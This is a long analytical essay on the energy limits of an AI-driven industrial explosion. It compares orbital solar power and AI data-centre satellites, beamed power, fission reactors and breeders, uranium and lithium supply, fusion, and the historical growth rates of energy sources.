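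The factories are the difficult part, because nobody has built one on the Moon. A lunar industry that began with 1,000 tonnes of satellites a year would have to double its output about 23 times to reach 10 billion tonnes. At one doubling a year, that would take about 23 years, and supply on Earth could grow a thousandfold in less time. Musk's petawatt would also need a trillion chips a year at the one kilowatt per chip he assumes, unless the power went to something other than computing.

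Musk also argues from the Sun's output, saying that a millionth of it would be about 100,000 times as much electricity as the world now generates, give or take a factor of ten. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth of that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. World electricity generation averages 3.68 × 10¹² watts, so the ratio is about 100 million, and Musk's figure is too low by a factor of 1,000.

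The mistake doesn't hurt Musk's conclusion, since it understates how much energy there is in space. But the total matters only if electricity generation grows well beyond a thousandfold. A thousand times today's generation would be 3,700 TW, about 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A hundred thousand times today's generation would be about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but only a billionth of the Sun's output. Musk is right that growth on that scale would require generating power off the planet, but that doesn't justify moving generation into space in the next 36 months.

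### Computing in orbit

Musk's near-term plan is to use the power in orbit. The satellites would carry AI chips and send down only data, so they would supply no electricity to mines, smelters or factories. They would affect the grid indirectly, by running computation that would otherwise draw power from it.

That demand is still small. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts, less than 1% of the world's electricity. It could grow enormously, and putting a terawatt of computing in orbit would avoid demand on the ground equal to more than a quarter of today's electricity supply. But Binder's fastest-growing economy spends only 0.5% of its output on data centres and far more on construction and machinery, so moving computing to orbit would leave most of such an economy's energy problem unsolved.

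On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million of these data centres under the name Starmind. A million AI1s, each supplying 120 kilowatts of steady power for computing, would use 120 gigawatts, equal to about 3% of world electricity.

The licence requires SpaceX to deploy the first satellite only by November 2033, and all one million by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris-limiting plan only for orbits below 600 kilometres, but Canales points out that the company's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher.

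Cooling looks feasible, though the radiators add mass. In a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and the heat radiated per square metre rises with the fourth power of temperature above absolute zero. AI1 has up to 110 square metres of radiators. If both faces radiate, they could shed its peak load of 150 kilowatts at about 70°C, ignoring the heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Musk said that running chips 20% hotter, measured from absolute zero, would halve the radiators' mass. This is consistent with the fourth-power law, since each square metre would radiate about 2.1 times as much heat.

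Independent estimates of the total cost are still unfavourable. Canales reviewed four models, in which computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 times to more than three times as much as on the ground. He used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but SpaceX itself warned investors in its filing that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Gizmodo, citing Reuters.

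Other companies are running or planning small tests. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, into orbit in November 2025 and used it to train and run language models the next month. According to The Next Web (2026), Starcloud planned a 200-kilowatt satellite for October 2026, with a target cost of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027 through Project Suncatcher, a partnership with the satellite company Planet Labs.

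### Beaming power to the ground

Energy collected in orbit has to be sent to the ground before a smelter there can use it. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) divides this process into six steps: a satellite collects sunlight, converts it and transmits it, and a ground station receives the beam, converts it back to electricity and delivers it to the grid. The two main proposals use different kinds of beam.

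A satellite orbiting 36,000 kilometres up stays above the same place on Earth and is nearly always in sunlight. It could send power down as microwaves, which pass through cloud with little loss but spread as they travel. From that height, a transmitter a kilometre wide sending 12-centimetre waves would cover a patch of ground about 10 kilometres across. Equipment this large makes sense only for very large plants, and NASA studied designs that would deliver two gigawatts.

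Near-infrared light has a wavelength about 100,000 times shorter than microwaves, so a one-metre mirror at the same height could keep the beam under 100 metres wide. Ordinary solar panels can turn the light into electricity, but thick cloud blocks it, and lasers waste more of their power than microwave transmitters do.

The next table shows how losses compound between the satellite's solar panels and the grid. The percentages are plausible round numbers for illustration, since nobody has built a commercial plant to measure.

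| Step | Microwaves | Near-infrared laser |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity turned into the beam | 80% | 50% |
| Beam that reaches the receiver | 90% | 85%, in clear sky |
| Beam turned back into electricity | 85% | 45% |
| Electricity delivered to the grid | 95% | 95% |
| Overall | 58% | 18% |

With these numbers, a microwave system would cut the orbital panel's fivefold advantage to about threefold. With an infrared system, the panel would deliver slightly less energy than it would at a good site on the ground, and the remaining benefit would be power at night.

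Overview Energy, a start-up, is working on sending power from orbit as infrared beams. In *Why AI's energy future depends on power from space*, its founder, Berte (2026), proposes aiming the beams at existing solar farms, which have land and a grid connection but stand idle after dark. In June 2026 the company was still designing the technology. Berte calls the remaining questions "primarily industrial", meaning how fast and how cheaply the company can build, but gives neither an efficiency nor a price. The plan makes clever use of existing solar farms, but it competes with batteries, which also let the farms sell power at night and are already on sale.

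NASA estimated that solar power beamed from orbit by microwave would cost far more than renewable power on the ground. It assumed that companies would develop two designs in the 2030s, assemble them in orbit in the 2040s and run them from 2050 to 2080. Electricity would cost about 60 cents per kilowatt-hour from one design and $1.60 from the other. With ground power at 2 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 12 to 31 times as much for the first design and 32 to 80 times for the second.

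The result depends heavily on the assumptions. When NASA combined several optimistic assumptions, including hardware that lasts 15 years instead of 10 and electric thrusters to carry the parts to high orbit, costs fell by 95% for the cheaper design and 93% for the other. The cheaper design would then supply power at about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, within the range for power generated on the ground. NASA describes the study as a first-order assessment of a technology with no operating history, and the study left out systems in lower orbits. Researchers at Caltech, who tested parts of such a system in space, were more hopeful. Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power* quotes the university's president calling space solar power "an achievable future".

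Cost aside, orbital solar power would require an enormous amount of hardware. NASA estimates that one system would weigh about 6,000 tonnes, more than 14 times as much as the International Space Station. Doubling the world's electricity would take about 1,840 two-gigawatt systems, weighing 11 million tonnes in total. Getting them just to low orbit would take 110,000 Starship loads. The energy they delivered would still end up as heat on the Earth.

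### Making more panels instead

The main reply to Musk is that the fivefold advantage in yield only reduces the number of panels needed, and panels are among the easiest things in the energy system to make. If SpaceX met its goal of 100 gigawatts a year, the satellites would need panels rated at about 75 gigawatts, while a good site on the ground would need 400 gigawatts of panels for the same output. Ten thousand launches would therefore save 325 gigawatts of panels, less than the world installs in eight months at the 2025 rate.

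Storage is a stronger point in Musk's favour. Steady output from those 400 gigawatts of panels would take about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, which would cost $160 billion at $100 per kilowatt-hour, or $16 million for each launch avoided. A Starship launch at the target price would cost $10 million. But SpaceX has not reached that price, and battery prices are still falling. Cheaper panels and batteries weaken the case for orbit because they reduce what each launch saves without making the launch cheaper.

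Patel also estimated that a terawatt of steady solar power would need about 1% of the area of the United States, and asked Musk whether going to space was really a way to avoid regulation. Musk replied that permits for so many panels would be very hard to get. He may be right, but governments can change permitting rules much faster than engineers can build a lunar industry, and his rockets also need permission to launch.

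Musk's companies have also shown how quickly data centres can be built on the ground. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the first part of xAI's Colossus data centre took 122 days to build, and the first part of its successor took 91. Together the two sites now provide about a gigawatt of computing. Matching that in orbit would take between 100 and 143 Starship launches, or most of a year at the rate regulators now allow. Musk says the gigawatt on the ground required a string of miracles, including running power lines across a state border, but doing the same in orbit with Starship would be harder.

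The reply gets weaker as solar panels cover more land. Binder's figure of 6,000 TW assumes panels on all the world's land, which people would not accept. Panels on a tenth of it would produce about 600 TW, or 160 times today's electricity generation, and growth beyond that would need another source. Solar power in space could be that source, but it would mostly depend on factories on the Moon.

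## The case for nuclear power: standard reactors, breeders and fusion

Nuclear reactors already supply on the ground the steady power that Musk hopes to collect in orbit. The average reactor produced 83.7% of its maximum output in 2025, according to the *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Reactors run at night and through dark, windless winter weeks, so a grid that relied on them would need few batteries. A nuclear plant that delivers a gigawatt occupies a few square kilometres, while a solar farm with the same yearly output covers about 100.

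Reactors also need very little fuel by mass. The world's fleet uses about 59,000 tonnes of uranium a year, according to the American Nuclear Society article *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (ANS Nuclear Cafe, 2025). Coal plants would have to burn about a billion tonnes of coal to make the same amount of electricity.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) makes a similar case in *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power*, and some large buyers of electricity agree. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026), a sceptical study from the consultancy E3 Analytics, lists Meta's agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035 and smaller ones by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of that power will come from existing plants or from closed ones that their owners plan to restart, so the deals are good evidence that companies want steady power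 but weaker evidence that anyone can build new plants quickly.

Nuclear power would also start from a small base. Reactors would have to produce about 12 times as much as they do now to supply all of today's electricity, and about 120 times as much to supply ten times that amount.

### Copying today's reactors

France switched to nuclear power faster than any other large country. After the oil shock of 1973, the French government committed its state utility to a few standard designs. Nuclear generation rose from about 61 terawatt-hours in 1980 to about 314 in 1990, doubling roughly every four years. With about 55 million people, France added about four gigawatts of reactors a year. If the world built reactors at the same rate per person, it could double its electricity supply in about seven years without robots.

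China is now the main builder. It has 64 reactors with a capacity of 64 gigawatts and another 37, with about 42 gigawatts, under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. If China finishes those 37 within five years, its capacity will have grown by two-thirds, a rate that would double it every seven years. Chinese crews build the same designs repeatedly, and they connected Zhangzhou 2 to the grid in 2025 after 62 months, while India's Rajasthan 7, connected the same year, took 163. But Couture and van de Wiel report that Chinese projects started between 2010 and 2020 still took about 45% longer than planned.

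The world average construction time is about twice the best Chinese times. Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, reports that the 16 reactors that joined grids from 2023 to 2025 took an average of 10.9 years to build, or 9.1 without one outlier. Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the figures come from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, a detailed annual count. By the same count, the world's nuclear capacity grew by only 1.5 gigawatts in 2025.

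Western projects have been slower and much more expensive. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 took 18 years and France's Flamanville 3 took 17. Couture and van de Wiel put recent Western reactors at roughly $8,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt, although the higher figures include financing or later inflation. The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, around two and a half times their budget. The IEA expects large reactors built on budget in 2040 to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in China and $4,500 in the United States and Europe.

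Very little of this money goes on raw materials. A typical reactor of the 1970s used about 40 tonnes of steel and 200 cubic metres of concrete per megawatt. At today's prices, that much ordinary steel and concrete would cost about $70 per kilowatt, or roughly 1% of the price of even a cheap Western reactor. Most of the rest pays for skilled work, specialised parts, inspection and interest during construction. Robots that replaced the workers could therefore cut the cost of reactors more than the cost of solar panels, which factories already make with little labour. This is the best reason to think that nuclear power's record under human labour is a poor guide to how it would do in an automated economy.

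Making more of the specialised parts would be harder. The largest reactor components start as steel ingots of more than 500 tonnes, and the few forges that can handle them can supply about 30 large reactors a year. Doubling the world's electricity would take about 3,700 reactors of 1.2 gigawatts each, which those forges would need more than 120 years to supply. Building more forges would take a few years, but the technology is familiar. Heavy-water reactors, which Canada and India already run, avoid the problem because they hold their fuel in hundreds of narrow pressure tubes instead of one giant vessel. However, each needs several hundred tonnes of heavy water, and making enough of it would require a large new industry.

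Most other reactors run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to 3–5%. Four suppliers own more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity, and Russia alone has 40%. Centrifuges are small, use little electricity and suit mass production, so robots could probably build many of them quickly. But they can also make material for bombs, which gives governments a reason to restrict them even if labour is free.

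Skilled crews are the scarcest resource today. Countries that stop building reactors lose the people who know how to build them, and the World Nuclear Association finds that the fastest programmes are those that never pause. It estimates that tripling nuclear capacity by 2050 would require about six times as many construction starts a year by the mid-2030s. If every government met its target, capacity would reach 1,457 gigawatts in 2050, about 3.4 times today's level, but more than a third of that, 559 gigawatts, has no identified project. AI systems could remove the shortage of expertise, since software that learned to build one reactor could direct thousands of crews at once.

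Construction time would still slow growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy powered by reactors grows slightly faster than one powered by solar panels and batteries, at 0.50 a year against 0.45, but only if construction takes no time. A reactor that takes five years to build has an average lag of about two and a half years. In the one-sector equation, that lag lowers the growth rate to 0.26 and raises the doubling time from 1.4 years to 2.7.

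This overstates the damage, because it applies a reactor's lag to every factory in the economy. The last column of the next table instead assumes that reactors make up half of the economy's capital and that everything else has an average lag of 0.3 years. The one-half share is a rough guess based on how far growth falls in Binder's model when reactors replace fossil fuels.

| Time to build a reactor | Doubling time if everything waits as long | Doubling time if only reactors do |
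|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 10.9 years (recent world average) | 3.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 17 years (Flamanville 3) | 4.8 years | 3.9 years |

Solar power with batteries doubles in 1.7 years with an average lag of 0.3 years, so it beats nuclear power in every row. For nuclear power to match it, robot crews would have to finish a reactor in about 14 to 19 months. The fastest large reactor so far, Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, built in the 1990s, took 39 months from first concrete to first electricity. Crews working around the clock might halve that, but concrete still has to harden, inspectors have to check thousands of welds, and operators have to test the plant in stages. Binder sets nuclear power aside as a basis for very fast growth because of these construction times.

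If reactors took five years to build and suppliers could keep up, tenfold growth would take about eight or nine years. That would be too slow for an economy doubling every year, but it would be the fastest expansion of energy supply in history.

### How long the uranium would last

For today's reactors, fuel is a tighter limit than construction time. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publish the standard survey of uranium, the Red Book, every two years. The NEA's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* reports the survey's latest figure of 7,934,500 tonnes of identified uranium recoverable at up to $260 per kilogram. The survey itself, *Uranium 2024* (2025), counts 5.9 million tonnes recoverable at up to $130 per kilogram.

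Geologists expect to find about 7.9 million more tonnes of uranium in ordinary deposits. Unconventional sources, such as phosphate rock that contains a little uranium, hold about 57 million more. The next table shows how many years these amounts would last if reactors kept using 59,000 tonnes a year, as they do now.

| Uranium counted | Million tonnes | Years at today's nuclear output | Years at 10 times | Years at 100 times |
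|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified, up to $130 per kg | 5.9 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Identified, up to $260 per kg | 7.9 | 134 | 13 | 1.3 |
| With undiscovered deposits | 15.8 | 268 | 27 | 2.7 |
| With unconventional sources | 72.8 | 1,230 | 123 | 12 |

At a hundred times today's nuclear output, standard reactors would use up all the identified uranium in about 16 months while supplying only about eight times today's electricity from all sources, which is less than one order of magnitude more. If uranium demand is 67,000 tonnes a year, as *Uranium* in the newsletter of Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, reports, every period in the table would be about an eighth shorter.

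If nuclear output doubled every 2.7 years, reactors would use up the identified uranium in about 14 years, by which time they would be producing about three times as much electricity as the world now generates from all sources. Each new reactor also needs two or three years' worth of fuel to start, which would bring that date forward by about two years. Uranium would limit growth much sooner if investors wanted fuel for a reactor's full 60-year life, because the identified uranium could supply only about 880 gigawatts for that long, a little over twice the present fleet.

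Identified uranium is a poor measure of how much exists, because companies look for more only when prices justify it. They spent $800 million on exploration and mine development in 2022, and a rush to build reactors would multiply that. Uranium could also become much more expensive without raising electricity prices much. A kilogram yields about 46,000 kilowatt-hours in today's reactors, so even a price of $260 per kilogram adds only about 0.6 cents to each kilowatt-hour. But mines take years to open, and higher prices can't create good deposits. Standard reactors could probably supply several times today's electricity for a few decades, but a lasting hundredfold increase would require a different way of using uranium or a different source of it.

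### Breeders and uranium from seawater

A breeder reactor gets more energy from the same uranium. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which seldom splits in an ordinary reactor. When its nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within minutes into neptunium-239 and then, over a few days, into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 splits as easily as uranium-235, so it can serve as fuel.

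To make at least as much fuel as it burns, a reactor needs more than two new neutrons for each one its fuel absorbs. One keeps the chain reaction going, another turns a uranium-238 nucleus into plutonium, and some always escape or are absorbed by the reactor's structure. With plutonium fuel, a water-cooled reactor gets only about two, because the water slows the neutrons and plutonium often absorbs slow neutrons without splitting. Fast neutrons yield about 2.4. Most breeders are therefore cooled with liquid sodium, which barely slows neutrons but burns in air and reacts violently with water.

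Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped to invent the water-cooled reactor, imagined a world powered by 7,000 breeders, each supplying five gigawatts, in *Can the Sun Replace Uranium?* (1977). Together they would generate an average of about 26 TW of electricity, seven times the present total, from about 40,000 tons of uranium a year. That is a third less uranium than today's reactors use, for more than 80 times as much electricity.

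At that rate, the 73 million tonnes of uranium in the last row of the table could supply a hundred times today's electricity for about 125 years, or a thousand times for about 12 years. Even breeders would therefore eventually need uranium from the sea.

Breeders are less helpful for growing quickly, because each needs a large stock of plutonium or enriched uranium to start. Weinberg's fleet would hold 175,000 tons of plutonium, or five tons per gigawatt. Its surplus of ten tons a day would add only 2% a year, enough to double the fleet in about 33 years. Weinberg was describing a world that had stopped growing. Designs meant to maximise the surplus could in theory double their fuel in about ten years, but that is still far too slow for an industrial explosion.

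Builders could start breeders on enriched uranium instead. Five tonnes of uranium-235 requires about 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, so all identified uranium would start roughly 8 TW of breeders, which could generate nearly twice today's electricity. Undiscovered and unconventional uranium might raise the output to about 16 times today's electricity. After that, the number of breeders could grow only as fast as existing ones bred fuel for new ones, unless uranium came from seawater.

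The breeders built so far have a mixed record. France's 1,200-megawatt Superphénix, the largest, started in 1985 but spent more than half its life shut down by faults or legal disputes, and the government closed it in 1998. Japan's Monju had a sodium fire in 1995, a few months after it first supplied power, and hardly ran again. India began building its 500-megawatt prototype in 2004, and the World Nuclear Association still counted it as under construction in September 2026. No other reactor in the world had been under continuous construction for more than ten years. Russia has done much better. Its BN-600 has run since 1980 despite early sodium leaks, and its larger BN-800 has supplied power since 2015.

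Cheap uranium stopped other countries from following Russia as much as technical problems did. A breeder saves fuel that costs only a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, but the reactor is more expensive and needs plants to separate plutonium from used fuel. The economics would change if demand for uranium grew a hundredfold. The sodium fires would also matter less, because robots could do repairs that are slow and dangerous for people.

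Weinberg worried more about accidents and weapons. He assumed one serious accident for every 20,000 years of reactor operation, or about one every three years in a fleet of 7,000 reactors. At that rate, a fleet supplying a hundred times today's electricity would have about five a year. Designers of newer reactors aim for less than one per million years of operation. If they meet that target, the larger fleet would have at most about one a decade. The plutonium problem seems harder to solve through engineering, because a bomb needs only a few kilograms.

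Seawater contains about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, roughly 60 times as much as all the sources in the table combined. Engineers have collected small amounts with plastic fibres that bind uranium as currents wash past. In the 2010s, American researchers estimated that this would cost very roughly $400 to $1,000 per kilogram. At that price, fuel would add about one to two cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour from a standard reactor. It would add almost nothing to the cost of power from a breeder, which gets more than 100 times as much energy from each kilogram.

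Extracting uranium from seawater is difficult because each tonne of water contains only about three milligrams. Fuelling standard reactors at a hundred times today's nuclear output would take all the uranium from about 1.8 million cubic kilometres of seawater a year, roughly twice the flow of the Gulf Stream past Florida. Breeders could produce a thousand times today's total electricity output from the same amount. Seawater could therefore remove the fuel limit on fission's growth, but only after somebody had built an enormous industry to collect the uranium.

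### Small and advanced reactors

Small modular reactors, which usually produce less than 300 megawatts, are designed to be faster to build. Factories would make most of each plant, and crews would assemble it on site. If that cut the build time to three years, the doubling time would fall to about two years, close to that of solar power with batteries. Small reactors also need smaller forgings. Doubling the world's electricity would take about 14,000 units of 300 megawatts, roughly the number of airliners Boeing and Airbus now build in ten years.

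Nobody has shown that factories can build reactors this way. Green points out that no small modular reactor exists or is under construction under a strict definition that requires factory production lines. Under a looser definition, China and Russia each have one plant, with a combined capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts, and five projects are under construction in Russia, China, Canada and Uzbekistan. Canada is already building a BWRX-300, one of the leading designs, and World Nuclear News reports that American regulators issued their country's first construction permit for one in September 2026, at Clinch River in Tennessee.

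Small reactors, however, lose economies of scale. A large vessel needs less steel per megawatt than a small one, and one control room or security team can serve a gigawatt almost as easily as 300 megawatts, which is why designers made reactors bigger. The IEA expects 40 gigawatts of small reactors by 2050 under present policies, 120 gigawatts with stronger support, and 190 gigawatts if they also become as cheap as large ones. Even 190 gigawatts would supply less than 5% of today's electricity. These forecasts assume human workers and ordinary demand, so they do not limit what robot factories could do, but they do show that those factories would have little manufacturing experience to copy.

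Advanced reactors differ from standard ones in coolant as well as size. Sodium and molten salt stay liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so reactors cooled by them can use thinner vessels that ordinary steelworks could make. Helium-cooled reactors run hot enough to supply heat for many chemical plants. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, plans to open a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming around 2030. Google wants 500 megawatts from the start-up Kairos Power by 2035, and Amazon is aiming for five gigawatts from X-energy by 2039. Most of these designs need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which few plants outside Russia can supply in quantity.

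An advanced reactor that proved easy to manufacture could be built in large numbers faster than today's models. But nobody will know which design is worth mass-producing until the first few reactors have run for some years, and a mistake repeated in thousands of identical reactors would be very expensive to fix. AI could speed up the design work more easily than the testing.

### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Most projects aim to join deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make helium and a fast neutron. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, too hot for any solid wall to hold, so machines confine it with magnetic fields or compress it so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

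Reports of progress often don't distinguish energy released by the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion reactions happen, from electricity produced by a plant. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a fuel capsule in April 2025, and the capsule released 8.6 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and the facility cannot turn the output into electricity. The next table lists the plasma results of the best-known projects separately from their plans for electricity.

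| Project | Plasma result | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, US | 4.1 times the laser energy that reached the target (2025) | None, and none planned |
| JET, UK | 69 megajoules in about five seconds (2023), less than the heating energy supplied | None; now closed |
| Polaris, Helion, US | Deuterium-tritium fusion at a reported 150 million °C (2026) | None to the grid; next plant aims for 50 megawatts from 2028 |
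| SPARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, US | Start-up planned for 2027 | None; successor aims for 400 megawatts in the early 2030s |
| ITER, France | Deuterium-tritium operation planned for 2039 | None, and none planned |

No fusion machine has yet delivered net electricity to a grid. Helion has the most ambitious target date for doing so. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy its power, according to the IEA, and Helion began work on the plant in Washington state in 2025. The schedule leaves little time to fix any problems its test machine reveals.

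Seawater holds a vast supply of deuterium for fusion, but the other fuel, tritium, hardly exists in nature and decays by half every 12 years. A plant would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons. Civilian tritium stocks of about 25 or 30 kilograms might be enough to start a handful of plants, but a one-gigawatt plant would burn about 140 kilograms a year.

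Tritium could still multiply much faster than a breeder's plutonium. A plant that made 5% more than it burned would gain about seven kilograms a year. If starting a new plant took five kilograms, the first could supply the second in less than a year. The 5% surplus and the five-kilogram starting supply are both guesses, and nobody has yet run a lithium blanket that replaces the tritium a plant burns, let alone one that produces a surplus.

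Lithium on land would also run short if fusion grew far enough. Most designs make tritium from lithium-6, which accounts for only about 7% of natural lithium. At a hundred times today's electricity, fusion plants would use up the lithium-6 in about 1.6 million tonnes of lithium a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the world's lithium resources at about 115 million tonnes, enough for about 70 years at that rate but only seven at a thousand times today's electricity. Seawater contains about 2,000 times as much, and some designs could also use the other form of lithium. Fusion could therefore grow further than standard fission reactors, but at the largest scales it too would depend on extraction from seawater.

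A fusion plant would probably be no quicker to copy than a fission plant. Most designs would boil water to drive a turbine and need the same cooling equipment and grid connection. They would also need superconducting magnets, a large vacuum vessel and robots to replace parts that the neutrons damage. A cubic metre of a water-cooled reactor's core releases about 100 megawatts of heat, while a cubic metre of ITER's plasma is designed to release less than one. The ITER machine will weigh about 23,000 tonnes and produce 500 megawatts of heat. A large fission reactor produces about 4,500 megawatts of heat in a vessel that weighs around 500 tonnes.

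ITER is an experiment, and newer machines could be much lighter. SPARC uses stronger magnets to get useful pressure from a smaller plasma. Helion hopes to draw electricity directly from the plasma as it pushes back against the magnetic field, which would remove the need for steam and leave much less to build on site. Fusion plants also can't have a runaway chain reaction, and American regulators decided in 2023 to treat them more like particle accelerators than reactors. If factories could ship a machine like Helion's in a few pieces, it might be quicker to build than any fission plant. That would be a reason to switch to fusion once it works, but an industry that wanted to grow before then would have to build something else.

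## The case that no energy source will grow that fast

Sceptics doubt that any energy source available before fusion would grow fast enough either. They argue mainly from the long history of energy systems, which have grown slowly. Some add that the energy industry uses energy, and that newer sources may leave too little for everything else.

### Two centuries of doublings

Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, reconstructed the world's energy use for every year from 1820 to 2020, counting food, firewood and animal fodder as well as modern fuels. Annual use grew 9.5-fold in a century, from 1,662 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1920 to 15,805 million in 2020. An industrial explosion would have to repeat that growth in three to seven years.

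The next table breaks the two centuries into successive doublings.

| Period | Years to double |
|---|---|
| 1820–1881 | 61 |
| 1881–1912 | 31 |
| 1912–1955 | 43 |
| 1955–1972 | 17 |
| 1972–2006 | 34 |

The doubling from 1955 to 1972 came when oil was cheap and Europe and Japan were industrialising quickly. Another reconstruction, Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*, implies a doubling time of about 16 years for roughly the same period. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and the next doubling took twice as long.

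Energy use grew somewhat faster where governments pushed investment hard. In Malanima's figures, it doubled in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union in the 11 years after 1950, while planners held down consumption to pay for heavy industry. That is still less than a fifth as fast as doubling every two years. World energy use has doubled fewer than five and a half times since 1820, and a thousandfold increase would take ten doublings.

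### The slow rise of new fuels

Vaclav Smil, a scientist known for his histories of energy, found that individual fuels also took decades to spread. In his 2014 Scientific American article, *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, he measured each fuel's growth from the time it reached 5% of world supply. Coal reached 5% around 1840. From then, it took 35 years to reach 25% and 60 years to reach half. Oil took 40 years to get from 5% to 25%, and natural gas took about 55.

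Smil concluded that a new energy source takes 50 to 75 years to gain a large share of the market, since people have to replace the equipment that burns the old fuel as well as the mines and wells that supply it. He saw no technical or financial reason for solar and wind to be quicker. The world used 20 times as much fossil energy in 2012 as in the 1890s, so solar and wind had far more to replace than coal did. Owners had invested at least $20 trillion in fossil-fuel equipment, and he thought they would keep using it even if renewable energy were free.

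Smil acknowledged that three fuels make a small sample and that cheap large-scale storage could speed up growth. Storage has since become much cheaper. PV Tech reports that the price of battery packs for stationary storage fell by 45% in 2025 to $70 per kilowatt-hour.

Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) replied to Smil that the forces that held back earlier fuels would not restrain solar power. Solar output has since grown about as fast as that reply suggested, but it is too early to say that Smil was wrong, because he times a transition from the point at which a source reaches 5% of supply. Solar supplied only 1.7% of the world's primary energy in 2025, or nearly 4% counting the fuel it replaced.

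National transitions can be much quicker. Ritchie (2021) points out in *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?* that coal supplied nearly two-thirds of Britain's electricity in 1990, just under a third in 2010 and about 1% a decade later. But British electricity demand fell after 2005, and the country already had plenty of gas plants. Closing old plants under those conditions is much easier than multiplying total supply.

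### Where growth curves bend

In *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009), Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked for the oil company Shell, looked at how much energy each new source supplied. They proposed that a new source grows about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, until it provides roughly 1% of the world's energy. Its supply then rises by about the same amount each year until the source settles at a steady market share.

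Over 20 years, a source that keeps growing by 26% a year becomes a hundred times larger, while one that adds 26% of its starting size each year becomes only about six times larger.

Malanima's figures suggest that growth does slow at around 1%, but that it doesn't have to become linear. Oil reached 1% of world energy around 1890, and its growth fell from about 15% a year to an average of 7% until 1973, when the world used 300 times as much oil as in 1890. Natural gas also averaged 7% a year for six decades after passing 1%. Nuclear power fits the rule better, since it reached 1% in 1974 and stalled within about 20 years. Even growth of 7% a year is slow for an industrial explosion, because a source growing at that rate takes ten years to double.

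Solar power followed the first half of the rule almost exactly. According to Ember, its output rose from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025. It passed 1% of world energy supply around 2023, yet output grew by 30% in 2025, the fastest rate in eight years.

But growth in annual solar installations has slowed, from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA expects installations to fall by 14% in 2026, from 634 to 547 gigawatts (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026), which would be the first drop in over a decade. Output reacts late to such a drop, since panels that start work in December produce their first full year of electricity the following year. Counts for 2025 range from about 510 to 664 gigawatts, partly because some statisticians add up the panels' ratings and others count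 what the plants can send to the grid.

The IEA expects only 632 GW of solar installations in 2030, about the same as in 2025. It forecasts a total of 3.6 TW for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That would bring solar capacity to roughly two and a half times its current level, and doubling again would take about ten years. If this forecast is right, Kramer and Haigh were roughly right about the point at which growth slows.

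In a larger study, *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues looked for the same bend in individual countries. They fitted S-shaped curves to the growth of wind and solar power in the 60 largest electricity markets. An S-curve rises slowly, then almost exponentially, and is steepest at its midpoint, after which growth slows. They measured growth at the midpoint as a share of each country's total electricity supply.

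In the typical country, solar added at most 0.6% of total electricity supply in a year, and onshore wind at most 0.8%. Growth was faster in small countries, reaching 1.8% for solar in Chile and 2.6% for wind in Ireland. According to the team's summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, solar in large countries rarely exceeded 1.1%, the rate in Japan. Most countries where growth had taken off already seemed to be past their peak growth rate.

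Solar has since beaten those rates worldwide, including the rate of the fastest large country in the study. Argus Media puts world electricity demand at 31,779 terawatt-hours in 2025, so solar's increase of 636 terawatt-hours was 2.0% of demand. One good year is not directly comparable to the peak of a fitted curve, but the average annual increase from 2022 to 2025 was still about 1.5%.

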